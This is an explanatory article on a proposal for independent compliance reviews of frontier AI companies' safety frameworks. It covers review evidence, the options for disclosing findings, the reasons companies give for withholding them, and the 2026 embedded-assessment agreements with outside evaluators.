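# Disclosure of Findings in the Frontier AI Compliance Review Proposal Co-written by John Lidiard

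## What did John Lidiard and his co-authors propose?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will keep severe risks from its models at an acceptable level. Hardly anyone outside a company can see whether it follows its framework, and many people inside cannot either.

In May 2025 John Lidiard and thirteen co-authors proposed compliance reviews as a possible remedy in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In a compliance review, a company brings in an independent outside reviewer to check whether it is keeping to its own framework. Lidiard and his co-authors work through six practical questions about these reviews, including who should learn what the reviewer found.

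### Why outsiders cannot check the promises

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first one that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's researchers later counted twelve companies with a framework.

A framework typically ties a level of capability to a set of safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining automated filters on dangerous use, controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security measures. An outsider with a subscription can try to defeat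 the filters, but has no way to find out who holds the exemptions or how well Anthropic protects the model against theft.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, found that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed". In its framework's first year, Anthropic finished some evaluations three days late, a minor breach that the public knows about because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Eight months after Lidiard and his co-authors published their proposal, Miles Brundage and colleagues concluded in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

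### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance reviewer compares a company's conduct with its framework but does not judge the framework itself. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to manage the risks. A company could therefore pass a compliance review by promising one short safety test before each release and running it every time, even if its framework protected nobody.

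In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two of Lidiard's co-authors, examined Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The older version implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level, though an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The new version drops the implied pause. Anthropic could now publish a report that finds the risk unacceptably high, explain why it is proceeding anyway, and still comply with its framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and on balance they prefer candour about constraints to promises the company would not keep. Even so, a reviewer could reach opposite verdicts on the same decision depending on which version was in force.

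Companies revise these frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Five of them date from 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A finding of "compliant" therefore needs a version number and a date.

Outsiders can do part of an adequacy review because the text of a framework is public. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew up *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* for this purpose, partly in the hope that poor public grades would push companies to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against a long list of criteria. Outsiders cannot do an equivalent exercise for compliance, because they would have to compare the text with information held inside the company.

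### A voluntary review

The proposal does not oblige companies to do anything. The company would commission the review, choose the reviewer, agree on what the reviewer may look at, and decide how much to reveal afterwards. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require the frameworks themselves, but a legal duty to have a framework is different from the outside check the authors proposed.

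Lidiard and his co-authors write "review" where many people would write "audit", apparently because they tend to use "audit" for checks backed by a law or an established professional standard, such as compliance audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. They switch to "compliance audits" when discussing what governments might one day require for safety frameworks. A company that pays for a check against its own policy is doing something looser. But they don't apply the distinction strictly, and they borrow from auditing practice throughout.

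Brundage and colleagues use a stronger term, "audit", for a broader task than a compliance review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit both verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. It therefore combines something close to a check of compliance with something close to a check of adequacy.

### The authors

Aidan Homewood is the lead author of the 2025 paper, and Lidiard is listed fourth of fourteen. The authors revised the paper in July 2025. They do not say who wrote which part, so its arguments, including the disclosure proposals, can be credited only to the group.

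Lidiard is a Research Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, where he works on UK AI policy. According to his GovAI profile, he was previously a senior policy advisor on digital technology in the UK government and supported the AI Security Institute's evaluations of how people might misuse AI models. He joined GovAI in 2025 through a programme of one-year visiting posts (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). GovAI's researchers also give AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and the paper is similarly made up largely of advice to companies on how to conduct a review if they want one.

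The authors left adequacy reviews to a separate paper, cited as "Lidiard et al., forthcoming", which does not seem to have come out. GovAI's list of its 2025 publications includes the compliance paper but nothing on adequacy reviews. The evidence for 2026 is weaker because it comes from two profiles that also omit the compliance paper. Lidiard's profile lists no publications, and GovAI's profile of Jonas Freund, who leads its risk management work and formerly published as Jonas Schuett, does not list the adequacy review paper.

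### The six questions

Lidiard and his co-authors ask who could conduct the review, what information the reviewer could consider, how the reviewer could assess compliance, what the company could disclose externally, how findings of noncompliance could guide development and deployment, and when reviews could take place. For each question, they outline a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. Companies may mix these approaches, and the authors think the first two are feasible for a leading company's first review.

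Disclosure comes fourth, after the choices that determine what there is to disclose. Two of those choices matter most here.

One is the evidence. The authors sort it into four tiers:

- Structural sources describe how the company means to govern safety: organisation charts, board minutes, public statements.
- Procedural sources record how it puts those intentions into practice, for instance process documents and approval emails.
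- Operational sources come from watching and talking to people. They include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a process from start to finish.
- Technical sources come from the models and the systems around them, such as evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

Suppose a framework requires a named officer to approve each release after studying the safety tests. An organisation chart would show that the officer exists, and an approval email would show that the officer signed. An interview might reveal that the test results arrived an hour before the deadline and nobody read them. The results would show whether approval made sense. A reviewer who saw only the organisation chart and one who examined all the evidence, including the test results, could both publish the word "compliant". Readers who do not know which evidence the reviewer saw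 cannot tell how far to trust that conclusion.

The minimalist approach relies on structural sources alone, and the authors concede that these give limited assurance of actual compliance. The richer tiers also draw on evaluation results, system logs and details of model architecture, which the authors rate as highly confidential, so a reviewer with stronger evidence for a finding also holds more material that the company will want to keep private. Interviews can also mislead, because employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement. The authors suggest anonymous surveys and stronger whistleblower protections in response.

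The other choice is the method of assessment, which determines how specific a finding can be. In the simplest version, the reviewer grades each commitment as it stands, either pass/fail or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work, and outsiders can follow the result because each grade matches a line in a document they can read. It works badly when the line is vague. Under one clause of Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company complies with that clause whether or not it seeks input, so a passing grade would be uninformative. Lidiard and his co-authors would replace such wording with conditions that trigger a definite action. They would also let a reviewer report that there is too little information to decide.

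A more exact method is a control framework. The company, or a firm that it hires, turns each commitment into objectives, and each objective into controls: concrete policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can test. The authors give a mock example. The objective is that a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe enough, stays accurate after the model's release. The five controls are:

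- two staff members with the job of monitoring the safety case
- an escalation protocol for incidents
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a quarterly review of the threats considered
- a check-in meeting after each release

The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and notes any deviations. A finding could then be as precise as "the company skipped two of four quarterly reviews", which a board can act on and an outsider can understand. This approach requires money and staff time, and the company loses some flexibility if the controls prove too rigid. The company's list of controls is also an internal document, so an outsider who reads that the company passed 45 of 50 would need to see the list to know whether those 50 covered the promises that matter.

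Lidiard and his co-authors also consider a process maturity framework, which grades how well developed a process is on a five-level scale. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, the bottom level is little or no forecasting and the top level is forecasting as good as that of the best human forecasters. They conclude that the framework probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, since compliance requires only one passing level.

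### Three benefits, one of which needs disclosure

Lidiard and his co-authors claim that reviews would increase compliance with safety frameworks and give assurance to people inside and outside the company. Assurance here means justified confidence for those who cannot check a claim themselves. They base their claim mainly on experience with audits in other industries, because they had no body of completed framework reviews to draw on.

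A review can improve compliance without being made public, because a reviewer can find a lapse and the company can fix it without anyone else knowing. An internal report can also reassure or alarm the company's directors and staff. But if the company keeps the whole review secret, customers and the government learn nothing from it, so it cannot assure them.

Disclosure may still affect the other two benefits, and Lidiard and his co-authors see arguments for and against it. Without outside accountability, a company may have little incentive to fix what the reviewer found. But employees and managers may be more open with the reviewer if the findings stay fully confidential, which may improve the review.

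Outside reviewers can also be wrong. They have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep large clients, and Lidiard and his co-authors warn that a clean result for a noncompliant company creates a false sense of security. They recommend making sure reviewers have enough information and expertise, and choosing a firm that does not also sell the company consulting or model evaluations. Reviewers have some reason to be strict because they want to protect their reputations, and that reason is stronger if outsiders can see enough of the review to notice mistakes.

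## Who would be told what a review found?

A review's findings could go to people inside the company and to outsiders, and Lidiard and his co-authors treat the two groups separately.

### Reports inside the company

The board and senior management would generally receive a detailed report of the findings, so that they can fix whatever the company is getting wrong. The authors say little about what the report should contain. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which shares several authors with the 2025 paper but not Lidiard, has a fuller list. An auditor's full report would cover:

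- which risks the auditor examined, what the auditor left out, and why
- how much confidence readers should have in the conclusions
- the conclusions, with any reservations
- the reasoning behind them
- what the company should do to fix any problems

An auditor might leave something out of a review because the company refused access to it. A director who sees only the conclusions might mistake that gap in the evidence for a clean result, while one who reads about the refusal can ask management to explain it.

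It also matters who sends the report. Lidiard and his co-authors write that "the company or reviewer" will provide it to the board and management. Directors who get it straight from the reviewer will read what the reviewer wrote, but if it goes through management, managers could shorten or soften it first, and the proposal has no rule against that. This matters most when the findings reflect badly on management. Lidiard and his co-authors note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, so the report may contain things those managers would rather not pass on. A company could avoid the problem by having the reviewer send directors and managers the same document at the same time, but the proposal doesn't mention this option.

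Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has examples of both routes to the board. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of its models' dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board, along with the internal feedback on it, so directors can see what colleagues criticised.

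Anthropic has a more direct route for complaints that it has broken its own framework. Staff can choose among several recipients, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on these complaints, including those Anthropic could not substantiate.

Lidiard and his co-authors suggest that a report similar to the board's could also go to other bodies that oversee safety at some AI companies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. In April 2026, after the paper came out, Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers. The company must now brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice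 of reviewers. But these powers concern Risk Reports and don't entitle the Trust to see the findings of a compliance review.

Employees could receive a lightly redacted version of the report under a non-disclosure agreement. They would still get a detailed picture of the company's compliance and the reviewer's recommendations, and the authors think this is less risky than disclosure to outsiders. However, they say only that employees "could" receive this version, so a company could follow the proposal and tell most of its staff nothing.

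Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for its Risk Reports. At least 200 employees get the unredacted final text, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic has also committed to something close to a compliance review. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its framework. The commitment does not specify who will receive the results, inside or outside the company.

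### Four options for outsiders

Lidiard and his co-authors describe four levels of disclosure to people outside the company:

1. **No information.** The company keeps the findings to itself, along with the fact that a review took place.
2. **A statement that a review occurred.** The company announces the review, for instance in a blog post, and may add the overall result. The process, the findings and any follow-up stay private.
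3. **A summary report.** The company publishes a short account of the review and its main findings.
4. **A detailed report.** The company publishes a full account of the process, the findings and what it plans to do about them, with confidential passages redacted.

Under the second option, a company could announce only that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance, or it could add that the firm had found it compliant. Readers would learn the result only if the company added the finding.

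This option comes from existing practice. Technology companies advertise that they hold certifications such as ISO 27001, an information security standard, but only show the audit reports to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Similarly, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) keeps the results of its power plant reviews confidential, but a plant can disclose that a review took place, as the Finnish operator TVO did in 2012.

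A summary report could come in several versions for different groups of readers. The authors suggest that the reviewer could write it, as often happens in finance, and that it could explain the context, method and any caveats. They also suggest that the reviewer could write the detailed report or at least formally sign it off. These are only suggestions, so a summary that the company wrote alone would still count as the third option.

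A company can also choose different options for different audiences. The authors consider four: the public, enterprise customers, industry bodies and relevant government bodies. An enterprise customer is a business that buys access to the company's models, so someone with a personal subscription presumably counts as a member of the public. In a footnote, the authors add that a company might also need to consider regulators, insurers and investors. Since they list regulators separately, by "government bodies" they may mainly mean ones that work with AI companies without regulating them, but they don't say so.

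### Three packages

The authors combine these options and audiences into three packages. The table uses "key stakeholders" for enterprise customers, industry bodies and relevant government bodies.

| Package | What the public receives | What key stakeholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A statement that a review took place; the company decides whether to add the result | Nothing more than the public |
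| More ambitious | The overall result | The summary report, privately |
| Comprehensive | The summary report | A more complete version with detailed results, under confidentiality agreements |

The choice of package depends on how a company weighs giving outsiders assurance against the security risks of sharing information. The minimalist package suits companies that put security first, and the more ambitious one suits those that give the two similar weight. The comprehensive package is for companies that put assurance first or can reduce the security risks.

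No package includes publishing the detailed report. The authors describe that option but don't suggest it, even for the company most committed to openness. They don't suggest complete secrecy either, so under every package the public at least learns that a review happened.

If a company stopped at the minimalist or more ambitious package, which the authors consider feasible for a first review, the public would learn at most the overall result. Customers, industry bodies and governments might see a summary, or nothing beyond the public announcement. The authors expect companies to move towards the comprehensive package as the industry matures, but they don't suggest a date for this or say how soon after a review the company should tell anyone about it.

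The packages also treat all key stakeholders alike. A retailer that uses a model to answer customer emails would get the same private version as a government body worried about biological weapons. The paper discusses giving governments more detail than others, but the packages do not include this.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues separate these groups. Relevant government bodies could get the same lightly redacted report as employees, and regulators would in some cases get the full report. The public would get a standardised summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the company's summary is fair. They don't propose a separate version for customers. Governments could therefore see more than under the comprehensive package, and customers might see less.

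### A worked example

The following case is invented, but it uses the five mock controls from *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release.

A company releases a model in January. In its safety case, it argues that the model is safe enough, given a list of who might misuse it and how. One of the company's five controls is a quarterly threat-model review, in which staff should check whether that list is still right. In November, an outside reviewer finds that the other four controls are in place, but that nobody has held a threat-model review since January.

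The safety case may still be correct, but the company has not checked whether the threats have changed. The reviewer gives an overall result of "partially compliant" and recommends putting a named person in charge of the quarterly reviews. The company agrees to hold the first one in December.

In the table below, the review stays the same and only the disclosure changes. This requires some mixing of approaches, which the proposal allows. A company that took the minimalist approach to everything would have no list of controls, because the reviewer would grade the framework's commitments as written. The table is also based on the assumptions that the company shares a redacted report with its staff, that under the minimalist package it keeps the result to itself, and that the private version in the comprehensive package includes the follow-up plan.

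| Reader | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | The full finding, the evidence and the recommendation | The same | The same |
| Employee | The missing reviews and the recommendation, without some sensitive details | The same | The same |
| Government body | A review took place | The result, and a summary noting that one of five controls was missing | Which control was missing, since when, and the plan for December |
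| Enterprise customer | A review took place | The same as the government body | The same as the government body |
| Member of the public | A review took place | "Partially compliant" | The result, and a summary noting that one of five controls was missing |

The board member and the employee learn the same thing under every package because the packages cover only disclosure outside the company. In practice, both could learn less than the table shows. If management rewrote the report for the board, "no threat-model review since January" could become "one control still in progress", and the directors might not realise that the company had missed every review since the release. If the company did not share the report with staff, an employee would know only what the public knows, unless someone else told them.

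Under the minimalist package, the three outsiders read an announcement that would be true whether the company had passed or failed all five controls. The company could have included the result, and would have had more reason to if the reviewer had found it fully compliant.

Under the more ambitious package, the public would see only the words "partially compliant," which could describe a company that missed a few meetings or one that lacked half of its safeguards. The proposal also has no rule for combining the results for individual controls into an overall result. Another reviewer might look at the same evidence and call the company "compliant" because four of the five controls were in place, or "noncompliant" because one was not. The public could not tell which standard the reviewer had used.

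A lot also depends on how the summary describes the problem. "One of five controls for keeping the safety case accurate was missing" would prompt a careful reader to ask which one. "The reviewer identified minor opportunities to strengthen periodic processes" might refer to the same finding, but few readers would guess from it that the company had not reconsidered the threats since January. Under the more ambitious package, the government body and the customer would depend on that wording. Under the comprehensive package, they could check the summary against the detailed results. The public could not, and the confidentiality agreements could stop the government body or the customer from pointing out any difference.

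## When should findings be withheld, and who decides?

In their 2025 paper, Aidan Homewood, John Lidiard and their co-authors give five reasons for companies to keep at least part of a review private: security, trade secrets, reputation, staff candour and legal exposure. These reasons don't all justify withholding the same information. For example, a company may have good grounds to withhold the description of a security weakness but not the finding that it is noncompliant.

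### Security

The authors give the most weight to security risk, the only drawback they set against assurance when comparing the three disclosure packages. A reviewer may learn which suppliers a company uses, how its security systems work and where they are weak. If the reviewer stores this information carelessly, attackers have a second place to steal it from. The authors worry most about the theft of staff know-how and of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

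They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is a study by Benaroch, which found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The second is a breach at Capital One. They say an insider at Amazon Web Services, the bank's cloud provider, noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive banking data. They consider this kind of abuse by a reviewer unlikely but possible.

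Both pieces of evidence are about access. By the authors' account, the Capital One insider learned of the weakness by taking part in the review, so keeping the report secret would not have protected the bank. The authors don't say that any of the 247 incidents began with a published finding. Their remedies also apply during the review, and the company needs them even if it plans to publish nothing. It can log which files the reviewer opens, divide sensitive tasks among several people, keep documents in a supervised room and vet the reviewer as it would vet a new employee.

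Publishing a finding creates a risk when it describes a weakness that still exists. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a company's filter on questions about biological weapons does not work in one language. Naming that language would help an attacker until the company fixed the filter. Reporting that the company had skipped its quarterly threat-model reviews would help an attacker much less, and publishing the review's overall result would give away almost nothing. Security is therefore a good reason to redact some passages of a detailed report, or to delay them until the company has made repairs, but a poor reason to withhold the overall result.

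The authors give another security reason for hiding the whole review, which is that attackers are less likely to target reviewers if nobody knows who they are. But a company could announce a review without naming the reviewing firm, although readers then could not judge whether the firm was competent or independent.

### Trade secrets, reputation, candour and liability

One reason to withhold findings is that a review can expose training methods, release dates and other commercial secrets. Anthropic gave this reason in December 2026, after a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version of a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter to the committee, writing that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could "accelerate other AI developers". White also accepted that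 the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

If the passages would speed up rivals, withholding them could benefit both the public and Anthropic. But a company could make the same claim about many technical details, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the passages. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that will hold it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The problem should be smaller in a compliance review. A finding that nobody held the required meetings contains no trade secret, though the evidence behind a more technical finding might.

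The case for protecting a company's reputation depends on whether the finding is right. Embarrassment over a correct finding is useful because it gives the company a reason to comply, but a mistaken finding harms the company for nothing. Brundage and colleagues address this risk without secrecy by letting the company correct factual errors in the draft and, where appropriate, put its objections on the record, but not rewrite the conclusions.

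Candour is a more serious concern, but most of the pressures the authors describe come from inside the company. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or follow an unspoken agreement to keep quiet. The board and management would normally see the detailed report even if the public didn't, so withholding it from the public does little to relieve these pressures. Private interviews and a report that doesn't reveal who said what would do more.

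Money is an exception. The proposal cites research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and it suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An employee who owns shares has more to lose from a bad finding if investors will read it. Withholding the findings might make that employee more open, but nobody has measured this effect in an AI company's compliance review.

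A review could show that a company knew about a potential harm and failed to respond properly, which could help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Keeping the findings secret offers only partial protection, because a court may order the company to hand over unpublished documents. Lidiard and his co-authors note that using a law firm as the reviewer could bring attorney-client privilege, which protects sensitive communications from disclosure in many jurisdictions. But they also rate law firms low on AI expertise, so a company that chose one for this reason might get a weaker review. The surest protection is to fix the problem, because the legal risk they describe comes from failing to act on a known harm.

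### Two precedents for keeping reports private

Homewood and colleagues support the option of announcing a review without its findings with examples from other industries, among them SOC 2 and WANO.

A SOC 2 report, common in the technology sector, is an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security. As with ISO 27001, customers and prospective customers can usually read the full report if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. SOC 2 itself gives no public body the power to demand answers, but customers have some leverage because they can refuse to buy until they have read the report.

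The comparison with SOC 2 supports keeping the details from the public while showing them to customers. It doesn't support the minimalist package, under which customers learn no more than anyone else. The comparison also has two weaknesses. SOC 2 reviewers work from published criteria that apply to many companies, whereas each AI company writes its own safety framework. A SOC 2 report also mainly protects customers, who can ask to read it, but someone harmed by a biological weapon that a model helped to build may never have been a customer who could read the findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

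WANO, the nuclear operators' association, shares the full findings of its peer reviews only with the operator. But nuclear plants also answer to regulators. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An American operator can speak frankly to its peers in private because a public authority can find out independently whether the plant is safe.

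WANO's confidential reviews of nuclear plants run alongside compulsory government inspection, which a voluntary AI review lacks. If the company keeps the findings private, the government may have no other way to learn them. WANO is therefore a good precedent for confidential review only where there is also compulsory inspection.

### Cherry-picking

The authors recognise the opposite danger, that a company will publish only what flatters it. Readers of a summary may suspect that the company left out the bad findings, and readers of a detailed report may suspect that the redactions hide embarrassing findings rather than secrets. Even a bare announcement may prompt speculation and questions from government bodies.

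The proposal's remedies are a report that the reviewer writes or signs off and a clear account of methods and caveats. These would help with some kinds of cherry-picking. An account of methods would show if the reviewer had seen only organisation charts, and a reviewer who cares about its reputation should hesitate to sign a misleading summary. But readers cannot tell from a list of methods which findings are missing, and having the reviewer write the report does not help if the company never releases it.

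Under the minimalist approach to timing, reviews are ad hoc, and the authors warn that companies might schedule them only when the signs look favourable. A company that also took the minimalist approach to disclosure could then withhold the result if it was still bad.

### When silence suggests failure

Under the minimalist package, the company decides whether to reveal the result. Withholding a result of one or two words does almost nothing for security, so this discretion mainly protects the company's reputation.

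Withholding a finding may not protect the company very well. Suppose 100 companies announce reviews, and the 70 that are compliant all publish their results. Readers can then infer that every silent company failed. With three grades, a "partially compliant" company doesn't want readers to mistake it for a noncompliant one, so it publishes too. Only the worst performers stay silent, a process economists call unravelling.

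Silence is weaker evidence of failure if some companies have another reason for it. Suppose that 21 of the 70 compliant companies never publish audit results. Then 51 companies are silent, and 30 of them failed. A reader should put a silent company's chance of having failed at about 59%, up from 30% before noticing the silence. That is a strong hint but not proof, and the suspicion is unfair to the 21 companies that complied.

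Readers also can't make the inference if they don't know that a review took place. A company that waits for the result before announcing the review can therefore hide a bad result without anyone noticing.

A public commitment made before the review would solve most of this problem. The company doesn't yet know the result, so its choice reveals much less about what the result will be. If it promises to publish regardless of the result, readers will notice if it withdraws after a failure. If it says it will never publish results and explains why, its later silence reveals nothing new, which is fairer to a compliant company with a real need for secrecy. Some suspicion would remain, because a company that expects to fail is less likely to promise publication.

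To be useful, such a commitment would need to name the version of the framework under review and the date the result is due. It would be stronger if the contract also let the reviewer announce the result when the company did not. Homewood and colleagues use similar reasoning when they suggest that a company define, before the review starts, which releases or other actions it would delay if the reviewer found it noncompliant. They do not extend the idea to disclosure.

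### Moving the decision away from the company

Later proposals and agreements give companies less control over what the public reads. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the auditor attests to the company's summary, and disagreements about redactions go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. The company can argue that a passage is dangerous to publish, but it does not make the final decision. Brundage and colleagues do not explain who would arbitrate, or how quickly. An arbitrator would need permission to read the disputed passages and enough technical knowledge to judge whether publishing them would reveal a real secret or only embarrass the company.

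Anthropic has tried a different arrangement for its Risk Reports, the regular assessments of its models' dangers. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets it redact text for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a short reason. In a full external review, Anthropic gives outside reviewers a version that omits only what it must withhold for legal reasons, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

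The reviewers assess the redactions as well as the report. They describe in general terms what is missing and say whether they accept Anthropic's reasons, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

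This lets the reviewers report to the public on the redactions, but they cannot restore a passage that they think Anthropic should have left in. Anthropic must hold a full review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the redactions leave readers of the public version unable to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. The policy also relies on the informal check that employees who see the unredacted text could object. Anthropic makes no similar promise about redactions in its annual compliance review.

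METR (2026), for example, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report. It published both versions, each with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see what METR had thought before the changes. The evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes five passages that the public cannot read, and METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on private material.

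However, rules about redaction do not cover a company's choice of words. According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two but added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference in wording.

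### Letting the evaluator publish

Charnock and colleagues, who include two of Homewood's co-authors on the 2025 paper, go furthest. They discuss embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. They adopt the 2025 paper's four disclosure options but have the evaluator publish instead of the company, even if the evaluator discloses only that an assessment took place, with its purpose and dates.

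Charnock and colleagues also recommend much more disclosure. They want a detailed public report at least every quarter, which none of the 2025 packages includes. It would cover the scope of the assessment, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The company would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

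The difference comes partly from the subject. Charnock and colleagues address companies' internal use of AI, where models and safeguards can change within weeks, so an annual report would soon be out of date. A check on whether a board received its scheduled briefings may not need a public report every three months. But Charnock and colleagues' argument about editorial control applies to both kinds of review, because a company has the same motive to soften a bad finding in either.

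John Lidiard and co-authors concede that detailed reports take more work, are more likely to expose secrets and may discourage companies from taking part. As one compromise, they discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but not the announcement that an assessment had happened. Readers would still see the company's name and the assessment's purpose and dates, and could draw their own conclusions from the missing findings. The final recommendation omits the clause, and they want guarantees that companies cannot block publication.

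Earlier agreements fell short of that. When METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The public version of a separate METR report on several companies omitted some context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues conclude that clear commitments about disclosure matter more than longer reports.

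### The agreements of late 2026

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, explaining that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish, so the public's view of a given risk may depend on which evaluator examined it.

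OpenAI followed in November with four AI research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a weakness. It is more harmful if the company is about to release a model and the report would have changed how customers or officials saw it.

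Two of the assessors have made it easier for outsiders to notice gaps in their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI kept Apollo Research away from a system, readers could learn that the group had not examined it, instead of assuming that it had and found nothing. This matters because the assessors' access is in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

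In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce set out what it would assess and what it expected to publish. The announcement works somewhat like a commitment made before a review, because outsiders will know to ask why if no report appears.

Both pilots are short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research. An assessor that hopes for a second agreement has a reason to soften its first report, even if the company never asks it to remove anything.

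## Would disclosure make AI companies answerable to governments and the public?

Disclosure could tell people that an AI company had broken its own safety framework, but it would not by itself give them the power to make the company comply. In the invented example above, the company held no threat-model review after January. A business customer who learned this could threaten to buy elsewhere, a journalist could report it, and a voter could complain to a legislator, but none of them could make the company hold the review. A government body could do so only if a law gave it the power.

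### Pressure from readers

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Aidan Homewood, John Lidiard and their co-authors argue that a published summary could make a company more motivated to deal with its shortcomings, and that a detailed report, including what the company plans to do next, would create strong incentives to comply. They don't estimate how strong these incentives would be, and the effect must depend on whether the readers have something the company wants.

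Public grading of AI companies gives a rough idea of what outside pressure can do. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. Meta rose from a D to a D+ and won some credit for a more detailed safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The index can't show whether grading works, because nobody knows what these companies would have done without it, but it does show that public scrutiny didn't stop four leading companies from retreating from prominent safety promises.

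The US regulator of audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, uses the threat of publication instead. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months, then publishes any that the firm has not addressed. Under a similar rule, the company in the invented example would have a year to restart its threat-model reviews, and if it did, the public would never learn that it had missed any.

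Publishing the problems a company has not fixed would work reasonably well for missed meetings but badly for security flaws, because the regulator would be revealing weaknesses that attackers could still use. Someone other than the company would also have to judge whether a repair was good enough, and a voluntary review has nobody to do that.

### Pressure from rivals

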